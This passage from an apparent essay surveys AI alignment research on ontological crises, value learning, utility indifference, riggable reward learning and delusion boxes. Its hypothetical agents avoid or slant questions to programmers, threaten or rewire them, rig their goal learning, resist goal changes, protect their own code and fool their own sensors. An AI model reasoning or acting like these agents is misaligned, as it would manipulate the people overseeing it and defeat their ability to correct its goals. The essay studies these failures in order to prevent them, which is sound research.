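To choose φ, de Blanc pairs it with a second map that leads from old states to new ones. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict an action's effect there, and translate the prediction back, the result should be as close as possible to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction. The models should also predict similar observations after translation. De Blanc adds up the mismatches, using a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and a program searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total. The result doesn't depend on how the states are named.

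De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the search, with the resulting utilities for de Blanc's goal and for a different one, standing on the third square from the left.

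| New square | Corresponds to old square | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's agent walks to the new right end, as most people would expect. The other goal, reaching the third square from the left, is harder to translate. In the original corridor of four squares, that square is also the second from the right, so the designer never had to say which description mattered. The map sends the agent to the fourth square of the new corridor, next to the right end. If the designer was counting from the left, this is a mistake, and no one could detect it from either model.

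The map also loses information about the middle of the corridor. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds for the two ends, but the new middle square returns to itself with a probability of only 0.28.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to finite state models, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. The search can also settle on one pair of maps even when a better pair exists.

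Another limitation is that the method can never conclude that a goal has stopped referring to anything, because φ has to match every new state to some mixture of old ones. For Tegmark's AI, it would look for states of the soulless world that behave most like the old states with many souls in heaven, and it might pick those with full churches. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) objects that writers on AI usually choose examples in which it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. The goal of standing at the right end of a corridor is one such example.

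### People, particles and spare change

Wei Dai (2012) says in *Ontological crisis in humans* that people face the same problem. He begins with a robot that collects spare change around the house. Its world model consists of everyday objects, and its utility function takes a list of those objects as input. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function can't process the new input, and the robot crashes.

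People's everyday models of the world are built from oneself, other people and inert matter. In these models, pain is something like a label attached to a person, and someone can be selfish by treating the object labeled "self" differently from the rest. Physics has no such labels, so an AI whose model consisted only of particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

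LessWrong's reference entry *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example of such a crisis. Wei Dai thinks this is a mild case at most, because the believer's new model of the world is the old one without God. Switching to a model made of particles would be far more drastic, and people have avoided it. They keep their everyday model and their values, and use physics as an extra tool for certain predictions, so they never have to decide which movements of particles are pain. Dai doubts this will still work if people can copy themselves or merge into group minds.

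People have made radical discoveries in physics while using an older model of the world to decide what they want, and an AI might do the same. This counts against Gillis's argument, in *The Orthogonality Thesis Ontological Crises*, that an AI capable of pioneering science has to be open to changes in its values. Gillis concludes that an AI firmly attached to paperclips could not make the discoveries it would need for runaway growth.

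Tegmark considers how a goal could be defined in terms of physics alone. If quantum effects are ignored, a fully defined goal would specify how all the particles in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. But time may have no well-defined end, and if the particles reached that arrangement earlier, it would usually not last. A function that rated every possible arrangement would have to cover more than a googolplex of them (1 followed by 10^100 zeros). Most would contain no stars, planets or people, and humans have no experience by which to judge them.

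Some quantities do have exact physical definitions, such as entropy, or the amount of computation the universe could perform. A goal about one of these would stay well defined however much the AI learned. But Tegmark sees no reason to expect that maximizing any of them would leave humans alive, and he knows of no final goal for the universe that is both definable and desirable. His standard is so high because he is considering an AI that decides the whole future. The traffic program's goal doesn't need to be defined for every possible universe.

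### Treating the stated goal as an estimate

In these examples, the goal is exactly what the designers wrote down. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky instead proposes *external reference semantics*, in which the written goal is a hypothesis about something outside the AI and can be wrong about it.

Suppose programmers want to delete one of an AI's three goals. If the AI regards its goals as correct by definition, it will resist, like the realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' model. If it regards its goals as the programmers' best description of what it should do, the deletion is evidence that the deleted goal was a mistake, and the AI has no more reason to protect it than any other false belief.

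The traffic program could understand its goal in three ways. If it takes its goal to be whatever its memory holds under the label "goal," it can replace the contents with something easier to achieve. If it takes its goal to be exactly what the description says, such as fewer collisions between vehicles, it will reject that replacement, but it will also reject its programmers' attempt to include cyclists who fall while swerving to avoid a car. If it takes its goal to be what the description is an attempt to describe, it will reject the easier goal and let the programmers include the cyclists.

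An agent with this third kind of goal has a reason to want the truth about the goal itself. If a plan has a 90 percent chance of fitting the current description, and the description has a 90 percent chance of being right, the plan has an 81 percent chance of achieving the agent's real goal. Doubt about the description usually doesn't affect which plan the agent chooses, because it applies equally to every plan. It matters when a plan would stop the agent from learning more. In Yudkowsky's illustration, an AI that asks its programmers which of two descriptions is right has a 90 percent chance of choosing correctly, compared with 50 percent if it doesn't ask. If choosing correctly is worth 1 and choosing wrongly is worth 0, asking is worth 0.4.

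Even a programmer's silence can be evidence about the goal. In one example, an AI that is 90 percent sure something is Friendly becomes about 95 percent sure if the programmer says nothing, because programmers are more likely to comment on what is bad than on what is good.

A change to a goal corrects it if the change follows from evidence about what the goal was supposed to be, and replaces it if the change has another cause, such as a programming slip or radiation that flips a bit in memory. Yudkowsky gives the analogy of an AI that is typing the word "friendly" when a stray *q* appears after the first two letters. The AI deletes the *q* unless it has some reason to think the new spelling is better. An AI can also apply this distinction in advance, by approving a rule that tells it to drop part of its goal if evidence shows that part to be mistaken, and rejecting a rule that tells it to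 drop that part for no reason.

If an AI attaches a number to each possible goal and the numbers change whenever a certain signal arrives, the signal may become its real goal, even if the numbers are called probabilities. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that believes its goal is to make its programmer satisfied with its goals. It plans to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction and expects his objections to end soon. Under external reference semantics, the programmer's statements are evidence about the AI's goal only because of what led him to make them, so the AI learns nothing about its goal from a statement it forced him to make. A learning agent may still have subtler incentives to bias its evidence.

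The AI will eventually ask how the programmers know what its goal should be. Yudkowsky wants it to learn both their judgments and the causes of those judgments, which he calls *shapers*. Suppose a programmer tells the traffic program to slow cars on Main Street because he wants to protect hospital patients and believes the hospital is there, but the hospital has moved. A program that has learned his reasons can keep the concern for patients, correct the address, and slow cars on the right street.

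Tegmark's AI could reason in the same way. If its designers wanted to send souls to heaven because they cared about people and believed that people had souls, the AI can drop the belief in souls and still care about people. But the designers may also have wanted to obey God, and then it is less clear what the corrected goal should be.

This design depends on the AI's trust in its programmers. They can make an honest mistake on one question and still be reliable on others. But if the AI catches them deliberately lying about something basic to its goals, it has reason to doubt nearly everything they told it, including that it can trust them. Yudkowsky calls this kind of collapse a *philosophical crisis*.

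### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) extends the idea from the programmers to all of humanity. In one example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving him the box he asked for would not help him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his *volition* is for box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

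Humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI acts on these wishes only where they agree. Correcting Fred's mistake about the boxes requires only that he know more. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. If Fred were the person he wishes he were, he would not hate Steve and would be horrified by the plan. Learning more about Steve might not have had this effect, so here the extrapolation changes Fred's motives as well as his beliefs.

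The further an extrapolation goes, the less reliable it becomes. Yudkowsky uses *distance* for how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person, *spread* for how unpredictable the result is, and *muddle* for how far it contradicts itself. Someone who would want a banana only when he didn't have one has a muddled volition. When spread and muddle are too great, a young AI should leave the problem open and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. It should also require much stronger agreement before doing something specific on people's behalf than before preventing something they would regret.

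In a June 2004 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky described such an AI as one that "defines itself as an approximation to collective volition." Like the traffic program that accepts the cyclists, it therefore keeps the same goal but revises its estimate of that goal as it learns more about what people would want. The procedure is only a starting point, since people might on reflection want the AI to replace it. Yudkowsky declared the essay obsolete in its own text after two days, because he had confused this starting point with a description of a good world to live in.

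*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that human values are too complex, and too much of them is implicit, for anyone to write them down as a utility function. The processes by which organisms tell good from bad evolved at different times and respond to different contexts, so they don't reduce to a single function. This supports his case against writing an AI's goal by hand. But it also raises a problem for him, because if the processes conflict, there may be no single set of wishes for an AI to approximate.

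### Is there a fact about which translation is right?

Learning can correct a goal only if there is something for the goal to be right or wrong about. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* considers people who have never distinguished mass from weight. An object on the moon may have more mass but weigh less than an object on Earth. The paper concludes that there is no fact about which of the two is "heavier" in these people's sense of the word.

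Suppose engineers have built a robot to fetch the heavier of two rocks, one of 30 kilograms on the moon and one of 12 kilograms on Earth. The moon rock has more mass but weighs only as much as a 5-kilogram rock on Earth. The robot can learn all of physics and still not know whether to fetch the rock with more mass or the one that weighs more. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that translation between languages is similarly indeterminate. McGinn points out in *Indeterminacy* that Quine's argument assumes the world itself is determinate. A rabbit is definitely not an undetached part of a rabbit, but there may be no fact about which of them a word refers to.

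Extrapolated wishes have the same difficulty. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) examines the view that people should value what idealized versions of themselves would value. This had been roughly his own best guess, but he found problems of circularity and indeterminacy in it, and came to doubt that it could provide a privileged standard without strong empirical assumptions. For example, a person might end up with different values depending on the order in which he learned things, and might approve of whichever values he ended up with. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions could lead to different endpoints, each the best by its own criterion. He would be content with any of them as long as people ended up in a good world.

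One commenter on Wei Dai's post replies that the old goal was already about the real world. One process turns the world into the agent's map, and another turns the map into a value. Running them in sequence gives a value for any state of the world, whatever it is made of. This would get the spare-change robot working again, but it would also preserve the robot's mistakes. If the old process would have mistaken a good photograph of a coin for a real one, the photograph would now count as money.

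Another commenter thinks the difficulty is that too many translations work. Many would have the robot collect the same coins in its usual surroundings and would differ only in odd cases, such as a melted coin. A robot that stays in the house loses little by choosing any of them. A powerful AI could lose more, because its search for the best possible outcome may lead it into unfamiliar situations where the translations differ. It could still prefer plans that score well on all of them and avoid actions that would permanently rule one out.

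Yudkowsky's defense in *Creating Friendly AI* is *renormalization*, in which the AI judges each part of its goals against the other parts and by how it acquired that part. Arbitrary additions should fail this test, since nothing else in the system supports them. He notes that human philosophers have no better method, and he calls his conclusion very tentative. The test may reject many bad goals, but two different sets of goals could both pass it.

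There may also be no answer to find. Wei Dai suggests that there may be no way to translate human values into physics that is principled enough to satisfy people who dislike moral arbitrariness, and that their nihilism would then be justified. Yudkowsky likewise allows that humanity may want nothing coherent, and holds that an AI that found this should not force an answer. Carlsmith concludes that people can't forever try to approximate an ideal self, and at some point have to create themselves by choosing.

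How useful truth is for keeping a goal depends on which of these accounts is correct. An agent whose goal is a fixed form of words benefits from learning how to achieve it, but gains nothing from learning that the words refer to nothing. De Blanc suggests that, before turning the agent on, programmers could translate its utility function into every model it might come to believe. Every hypothesis would then have utilities, as Good's theorem requires, and the agent could investigate freely. But it would have no reason to ask whether the translation was faithful. An agent that treats its goal as an estimate would have a reason, because the answer could show that it has been pursuing the wrong thing.

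Even that agent gains nothing from further evidence once the remaining translations of its goal fit all the facts equally well. The robot with the two rocks could ask its makers which meaning of "heavier" they intended. But they had never thought about the difference, so their answer would be a new decision, and the robot could not check whether it was correct.

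## When would an agent avoid evidence about its own goals?

An agent that treats its stated goal as an estimate can improve the estimate by asking the people who wrote the goal. But their answer may leave it with a harder goal. An agent that takes this into account may prefer not to ask, or may try to get the answer it wants.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, studies agents that learn their values from people while they operate. Such an agent needs some values from the start, because otherwise it would have no reason to do anything, including learn. These early values can then affect which values it acquires later, an effect Armstrong calls *motivated value selection*.

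His agent is uncertain which of several utility functions is correct. It considers each possible world w, which includes any answers the agent receives there, and picks the action a with the highest value:

Value of a = sum over worlds w of P(w given the evidence and a) × [sum over utility functions u of P(u is correct given w) × u(w)]

### Cake or death

In Armstrong's example, an agent is unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people, and gives each a 50 percent chance of being right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Each cake is worth 1 if it should bake, and each death is worth 1 if it should kill. It can first ask its programmer, whose answer will settle the question. By the formula, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If it doesn't ask, its best option is to cause three deaths, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it asks.

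A small mistake in the design reverses this. Suppose the agent judges outcomes by its present probabilities, even in worlds where the programmer has already answered. It then values a cake at 0.5 even after hearing that cakes are right, and three deaths at 1.5 even after hearing that deaths are right. Asking is worth the average of these, which is 1. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent prefers not to ask.

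The correct formula doesn't prevent every kind of avoidance. Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake." If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays undecided, because in this design only hearing the answer changes its values. While undecided, it values three deaths at 1.5, so it doesn't ask and kills three people, even though it knows what the programmer would have said. If it could make three cakes but only one death, it would give up some utility to get the answer.

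An agent can also slant a question. Armstrong suggests that it might choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, use ambiguous words, or describe a case in a way that tends to produce the reply it wants. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and answer its own question. *Proper value learning through indifference*, an online post, points out that a self-modifying agent could also alter its own updating process, perhaps just by choosing the order in which it handles evidence. Its programmers might not notice, since it may understand that process better than they do.

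An ideal agent can't steer its factual beliefs in this way. If it gives rain a probability of 0.5 and is about to read a forecast, it may end up more or less confident, but the average of its possible later probabilities has to be 0.5. If the average were higher, it should already be more confident. Armstrong wants the same to hold for values, for every utility function u and every action a:

Expected later probability that u is correct, given a = present probability that u is correct

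An agent that obeys this rule and knows that the programmer will say "cake" already values cake, so it gains nothing by not asking.

But the rule fails for statements that mix facts and values. Suppose the agent can make either three of whichever is easier, cake or death, or one of the other, and will learn which is easier before it acts. It expects a value of 1.5, because it will make three of the easy thing, which has an even chance of being right. Now a reliable source is about to say that the hard thing is the right one. After hearing this, the agent would make one of the hard thing, worth 1, so it would rather not hear it. The rule is still satisfied, because cake and death remain equally likely to be right. Armstrong therefore strengthens the rule so that it holds conditional on every fact. If death turns out to be easy, the agent must already think death is wrong, whether or not it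 has heard the source.

Under the stronger rule, an agent has no reason to avoid any free information, and it wants information about its values only to make better decisions. Armstrong did not know how to build such an agent and was unsure whether the rule was too strict to be useful.

### Making the agent indifferent

Armstrong's alternative is an agent that doesn't care whether its goal changes. Suppose programmers send a signal that tells it to replace utility function u with v. The signal passes through a random device that almost always lets it through, but has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. Before the signal, the agent maximizes u plus a constant C. When the signal arrives, it switches to

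v − (expected v if the signal gets through) + (expected u if the device blocks it) + C

The agent thus gives up what it expects from the new goal and receives what it would have expected from the old one. Suppose C is 0, and the traffic program expects 8 from keeping its old goal and 3 from switching to a new one. After the switch, it expects 3 − 3 + 8 = 8. If it first manipulates its programmers into giving it an easier goal, from which it expects 5, its total is 5 − 5 + 8, also 8. It therefore has no reason to block or hurry the change, or to influence which goal it gets.

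Before the change, the agent acts as if it thought the change would never happen, although it knows the change will almost certainly happen. Armstrong first used indifference for an off switch, where others had suggested making an AI believe that nobody would ever press the button. Like Yudkowsky, he thought it dangerous to rely on an AI believing something false. Indifference produces the same behavior by changing what the agent values while leaving its beliefs accurate.

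The method has several drawbacks, including that it requires limits on how much utility the agent can produce. The agent also plans badly around the change. Suppose the program can use a one-time measure to prevent five accidents tonight or six next week, and its programmers will give it an unrelated goal tomorrow. It will wait, because waiting prevents more accidents if the signal fails. But by next week, preventing accidents will no longer be its goal. The agent will also sacrifice anything it is going to value later for a tiny gain now. Armstrong, citing work he did with Nate Soares and others, adds that the agent may not protect the code that updates its goals, and might build other agents without such code.

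An indifferent agent also has no incentive to discover what its goals should be. The traffic program would let its programmers add cyclists to its goal, but it would not ask them whether the goal should include cyclists.

### Forcing an answer

Whether an agent asks honestly depends on how it scores what happens afterward. Suppose the right goal is either A or B, with equal probability. Pursuing A yields 10 if A is right and 0 if B is right. Pursuing B yields 4 if B is right and 0 if A is right. The agent can ask someone who knows, pursue A without asking, or force that person to say "A." There are three ways it might score these options:

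| Option | By its present 50–50 mixture of goals | By whichever goal it ends up with | By the goal that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask honestly | 3.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Pursue A without asking | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Force the answer A | 5 | 10 | 5 |

If the agent asks honestly, it can pursue the right goal in either case, for an expected score of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. An agent that scores itself by whichever goal it ends up with does better by forcing the answer "A", since it will then want A and get 10. An agent that scores itself by the right goal values the forced answer at only 5, because forcing someone to say "A" doesn't make A right, so it asks honestly.

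The agent that uses its present mixture makes the mistake from the first cake example. It values pursuing A at 5 and pursuing B at 2, whatever answer it hears. It therefore values asking at 3.5, which is less than pursuing A, so it doesn't ask. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the agent expects the answer to make it choose acts it now considers worse.

The honest agent's behavior is consistent with the finding by Everitt and colleagues that an agent keeps its goals only if it judges the future by its present utility function. The honest agent uses a single unchanging function, which gives 10 for pursuing A if A is right, 4 for pursuing B if B is right, and 0 otherwise. The answer changes only the agent's belief about which goal is right. The agent would also refuse to rewrite itself to conclude "A" regardless of the evidence, since that would be worth 5, the same as forcing the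 answer.

### Learning that an agent can't rig or influence

The honest agent needs a way of learning its goal that its own actions can't bias. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two conditions for this. In the paper, a *reward function* is a rule that gives a number to each complete history of the agent's actions and observations. A *learning process* gives the probability of each reward function R after each complete history h. This definition is broad enough to include an agent that writes down a goal for itself and adopts it.

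A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on the environment the agent is in, and the agent is just working out which environment that is:

P(R given h) = sum over environments m of P(R given m) × P(m given h)

The agent's actions can reveal facts about m, but they can't change P(R given m).

The other condition uses the average of the reward functions that are still possible after a history:

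e(h) = sum over reward functions R of P(R given h) × R

A process is *unriggable* if, at every point, the expected value of this average is the same whatever policy the agent follows from then on. In other words, the following sum does not depend on the policy π:

Sum over complete histories h of P(h given the history so far and π) × e(h)

Forcing the answer breaks this condition, because it gives all A, whereas asking honestly gives half A and half B on average.

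Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent can't change the average of its later probabilities for the environments by choosing what to observe. The converse holds in a weaker form. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues can construct an uninfluenceable one that has the same e(h) and leads to the same best behavior, if they can use a large enough set of environments.

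Their running example is a child who may become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. What the child believes about the parents determines which conditions hold:

| Child's belief | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Uninfluenceable |
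| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If all four combinations are equally likely, the parents may disagree. The child's career would depend on which parent the child asked, so no fact about the world would settle which career was right. The child just doesn't know enough to exploit this. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a later online post, argues that such a process is unstable. If the child finds the father's diary and learns that he would say "doctor," asking him has no chance of producing "banker," while asking the mother still has a 0.5 chance. Learning this true fact makes the process riggable. This wouldn't happen if both answers had a common cause. The post's example is a ghost that speaks through whichever parent the child asks.

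An unriggable process can still lead to bad behavior. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal so that it will want its opponent to win. Whether or not it does this, it has a 0.5 chance of ending up wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its goal. Replacing this process with the equivalent uninfluenceable one wouldn't help, because the agent's optimal behavior would be the same.

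A riggable process can even lead an agent to choose something certain to be worse by every reward function it might learn. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor." Being a banker is worth 10 by the banker's reward function, and being a doctor is worth 1 by the doctor's. If asking the mother loses 1 point by both functions, the child still asks her, for a total of 9. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes such a choice. For any riggable process, they can relabel the reward functions so that the best policy does.

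### Asking what someone would have said

The same paper offers a general way to make a learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximize the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. Suppose instead that its goal is the reward that someone would have written if nobody had turned the agent on. It can still put a message in the envelope, but doing so tells it nothing about what would have been there. Formally, the programmers choose a default policy, and each environment determines what the agent would have learned by following it:

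P(R given m) = sum over complete histories h of P(h given the default policy and m) × P(R given h)

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small simulated grid. The father was one step from the agent's starting square, and the mother was two steps away on the other side. The agent could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. A standard agent took as its goal the answer of the first parent it asked, and gave both careers equal weight if it never asked. A counterfactual agent's goal was the career the mother would have named if asked. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct when they scored both agents.

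| What the agents believed | What the standard agent did | Standard agent's own score | Its correct score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker," father "doctor" | Asked the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Took the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asked the father, who was closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

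The standard agent spent extra steps asking the mother even when it already knew she would say "banker." It avoided both parents when they were sure to say "doctor," to keep giving half its weight to being a banker. Both mistakes happened because only hearing an answer could change its goal. The counterfactual agent acted on what the mother would say without asking her.

To use this method, someone has to carefully define beforehand what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues say a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. Programmers who want to keep correcting the traffic program's goal in ways they haven't foreseen would therefore have to accept some risk of manipulation.

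Neither condition guarantees a good goal. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduced the 2020 paper, imagines an agent that is certain from the start that its goal is to make its teacher smile. Nothing the agent does can change that goal, so it can't rig the learning process, but it still has a reason to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling.

### Why people flinch from facts

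People also resist evidence that seems to threaten their goals. LessWrong's *Bucket Errors* retells an example from the rationality writer Anna Salamon, in which a child who wants to be a writer has written "oshun" for "ocean." When her teacher corrects her, she refuses to believe that she has misspelled the word, bursts into tears, and hides in a closet.

Salamon thinks the child has put separate questions into one mental "bucket," so they all have to get the same answer. These include whether she spelled the word correctly and whether she may keep trying to be a writer. If she admits the mistake, she will also conclude that she has to give up writing. That conclusion is false and would harm her much more than a misspelled word. Her refusal therefore protects her goal and keeps her from making a more serious error.

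Salamon's remedy is to separate learning a fact from deciding what to do about it before she faces the fact. She once noticed she was rushing to buy a pizza before she could think about the cost. She promised herself that she could still have it if she wanted it after thinking it through, and her reluctance to think disappeared. In other cases, she asks what would be so bad about learning something, and lists the decisions that the information would not force her to make.

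The agent that avoids hearing "cake" is right that the answer will replace its goal, because its designers built it that way. The child may also be right that she would give up writing if she admitted the mistake, but only because she wrongly thinks that writers never misspell words. Correcting that belief would remove her reason to avoid admitting the mistake, whereas the agent would have to be redesigned.

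Some resistance to evidence may be harder to separate from a person's goals. In *Identity-protective reasoning*, Flores (2025) discusses people's reluctance to change beliefs tied to their political affiliation, nationality or gender. She defends some of this reluctance, arguing that it can help people resist a dominant ideology.

### Would valuing truth for its own sake help?

Suppose the agent choosing between A and B also places a value t on knowing which goal is right. Asking honestly is now worth 7 + t. If the agent scores itself by whichever goal it ends up with, forcing the answer is still worth 10, so it asks honestly only if t is more than 3. If A were worth 1,000 instead of 10, asking honestly would be worth 502 + t and forcing the answer 1,000, so t would have to be more than 498. Valuing truth can outweigh the incentive to force the answer but doesn't remove it, and for any fixed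 t, a large enough value for A would make forcing the answer the better option. Only an agent that wanted nothing but knowledge would have no other goal at risk from the answer.

Even this assumes that the agent values the truth about which goal is right. If it values only accurate beliefs about the goal it actually has, it loses nothing by forcing the answer, because it ends up wanting A and correctly believing that it wants A. The agent that killed three people wasn't missing any truth either. It knew that the programmer would say "cake," but that knowledge had no effect on its goal until she said it.

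Armstrong thinks it may be wise to make an agent seek out its values, at least early on, but warns that this brings back some avoidance of evidence. An agent that wants to have learned its values may avoid a person who is likely to contradict its earlier teachers, because that person could make it "unlearn" what those teachers taught it. He would therefore start with an agent that has no reason to avoid evidence, so that designers can calculate the effect of adding a desire to learn. Such a desire could lead the indifferent traffic program to ask about cyclists.

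A stronger love of truth might not be enough for the child either. It could lead her to admit that she misspelled "ocean" while she still believed that writers never misspell words. She would then correct her spelling but wrongly give up writing.

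## What happens if truth is made a goal in its own right?

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau compared an agent whose only goal is knowledge with three that have other goals. They asked which of the four would use a *delusion box*, an imaginary device that lets an agent alter its own observations.

### Four agents with a delusion box

At each step, one part of an agent's action affects the outside world and the other part programs the box. The box receives what the world would have shown the agent and outputs what the agent actually sees. It starts by passing everything through unchanged, and the agent has to learn from experience that the box exists. The box represents any shortcut a capable agent might use to control its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its rewards.

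The agents are idealized. Each begins with a probability for every computer program that could be producing its observations, discards the programs that its observations contradict, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. No real computer could do all of this. The agents differ mainly in what they count as utility:

| Agent | What it wants | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
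| Reward-seeking | A high reward signal, which is part of what it observes | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that mark a goal as achieved, as soon as possible | Shows itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | To predict its next observation correctly | Makes its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | To rule out as many possible environments as it can | Mostly leaves it alone |

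The reward-seeking agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists to try to use it. Let P be its probability that it has a box, and let r be the average reward it expects without using one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P per step, while not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if every world without a box would give the agent perfect rewards. The agent will therefore use the box once P is above 1/(2 − r), which is about 0.67 if r is 0.5 and about 0.91 if r is 0.9.

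The goal-seeking agent may choose the box even if the probability of having one, P, is much lower. Its utility halves with every step it takes to reach the goal. If the box could show it success in 3 steps and the real work would take 10, using the box is worth at least P/8 and doing the work is worth 1/1,024, so a 1 percent chance of having a box is enough. Everitt and colleagues' chess-playing AI had to replace its utility function before it could stop caring about chess, but these agents keep their goals and deceive themselves to achieve them.

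The prediction-seeking agent wants its expectations to be correct, and it can achieve this by programming the box to show it only zeros and predicting a zero every time. It then stops learning about the world, though it need not believe anything false, since it can know that the zeros come from the box. Designers who want an agent to value truth therefore can't just reward it for accurate beliefs, because it can improve its accuracy by limiting what it has to predict.

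### Why the knowledge-seeking agent looks at the world

The knowledge-seeking agent wants its expectations to fail. It scores a history h, meaning everything it has done and observed, by how few environments are still possible:

Utility of h = −(sum of the prior probabilities of all environments consistent with h)

The agent counts this score only at a fixed number of steps in the future, so it will accept learning little now if that means it will know more later.

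Suppose an agent starts with 16 equally likely environments, 8 of which contain a delusion box. When it finds out that it has a box, 8 environments remain, with a total prior probability of 0.5, so its utility is −0.5. If it then programs the box to show zeros, it will see zeros in all 8, which rules out nothing and leaves its utility at −0.5. If it instead leaves the box alone and makes three observations that each eliminate half of the remaining environments, only one is left, and its utility rises to −0.0625. Deceiving itself doesn't raise this agent's utility because it wrote the box's program and already knows what the box will show.

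Ring and Orseau argue for this but don't fully prove it. Their argument covers an ideal agent that already knows the true environment when it chooses its actions, and they expect an agent that has to learn the environment to behave similarly. They also claim only that the agent won't use the box consistently. It might still use the box occasionally, for example to find out how it works.

In the second half of the paper, the environment can read and rewrite an agent's code. A reward-seeking agent with a box can have perfect rewards forever unless something changes its program, so its only remaining concern is survival. Under simplified conditions, it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its original code. A goal-seeking agent might first seek safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then deceive itself. The prediction-seeking agent must look out for danger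 to live longer, but looking exposes it to prediction errors.

The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, since it can't keep learning if it can't choose its actions intelligently. This makes it more cautious, but survival alone doesn't achieve its goal. A survival agent, whose only goal is to survive, can even stop learning. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever it takes a certain action. The agent will eventually stop taking that action, and if the action later became harmless, it would never find out.

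They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best choice for an artificial general intelligence, because only it behaves as designed. This recommendation is weaker than it may sound. A traffic program with this goal would learn little from lights that worked as usual, so it might turn every light at a junction green to see what the drivers did. This could cause crashes, even though the program would not deceive itself about them.

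### Hibbard's agent, which cares about the world

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, looks for a remedy for agents with many kinds of goals, and considers a goal of pure knowledge too specialized for that. He starts with the example of his own dogs, which are out of sight. Because he can't hear them, he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He wants them to be happy, and he judges whether they are by his mental model of the house rather than by what he sees at the moment, so he has a reason to avoid any delusion that would spoil the model. A movie also changes what he sees, but he uses it to update his model of a make-believe world.

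His agent works in the same way. It first infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, and then calculates utility from what the model implies about the world's hidden states:

Utility of h = sum over possible sequences z of hidden states of P(z given h and the model) × utility of h and z together

In one of Hibbard's two examples, the world contains something like a switch that is either on or off. The switch keeps its position for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent tries to guess the next position and scores 1 when it is right. It can watch the switch, or it can make its sensor show whatever it likes. The agent chooses to watch, because it is then right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it always faked its observations, it would have to guess blindly and would average 0.5.

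An agent with almost the same goal, scored on whether its guess matched what the sensor showed, would do the opposite. It could make the sensor agree with every guess and get an average score of 1.

In Hibbard's other example, the agent's goal concerns a variable it can never observe directly. The agent has to infer it from two visible variables, which follow a regular pattern that has a 1 percent chance of breaking at each step. The agent might miss a break during any step it spends looking at fake observations, so its guesses get worse until they are no better than chance.

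In both cases, the agent avoids delusion because it needs accurate estimates to choose well, which is also why free evidence is worth having under Good's theorem. But Hibbard points out that if the environment is deterministic and the agent has learned an accurate model of it, further observations have no value to the agent. It would then have no reason to prefer seeing the real world to seeing the output of the box, though its actions would still serve its goal.

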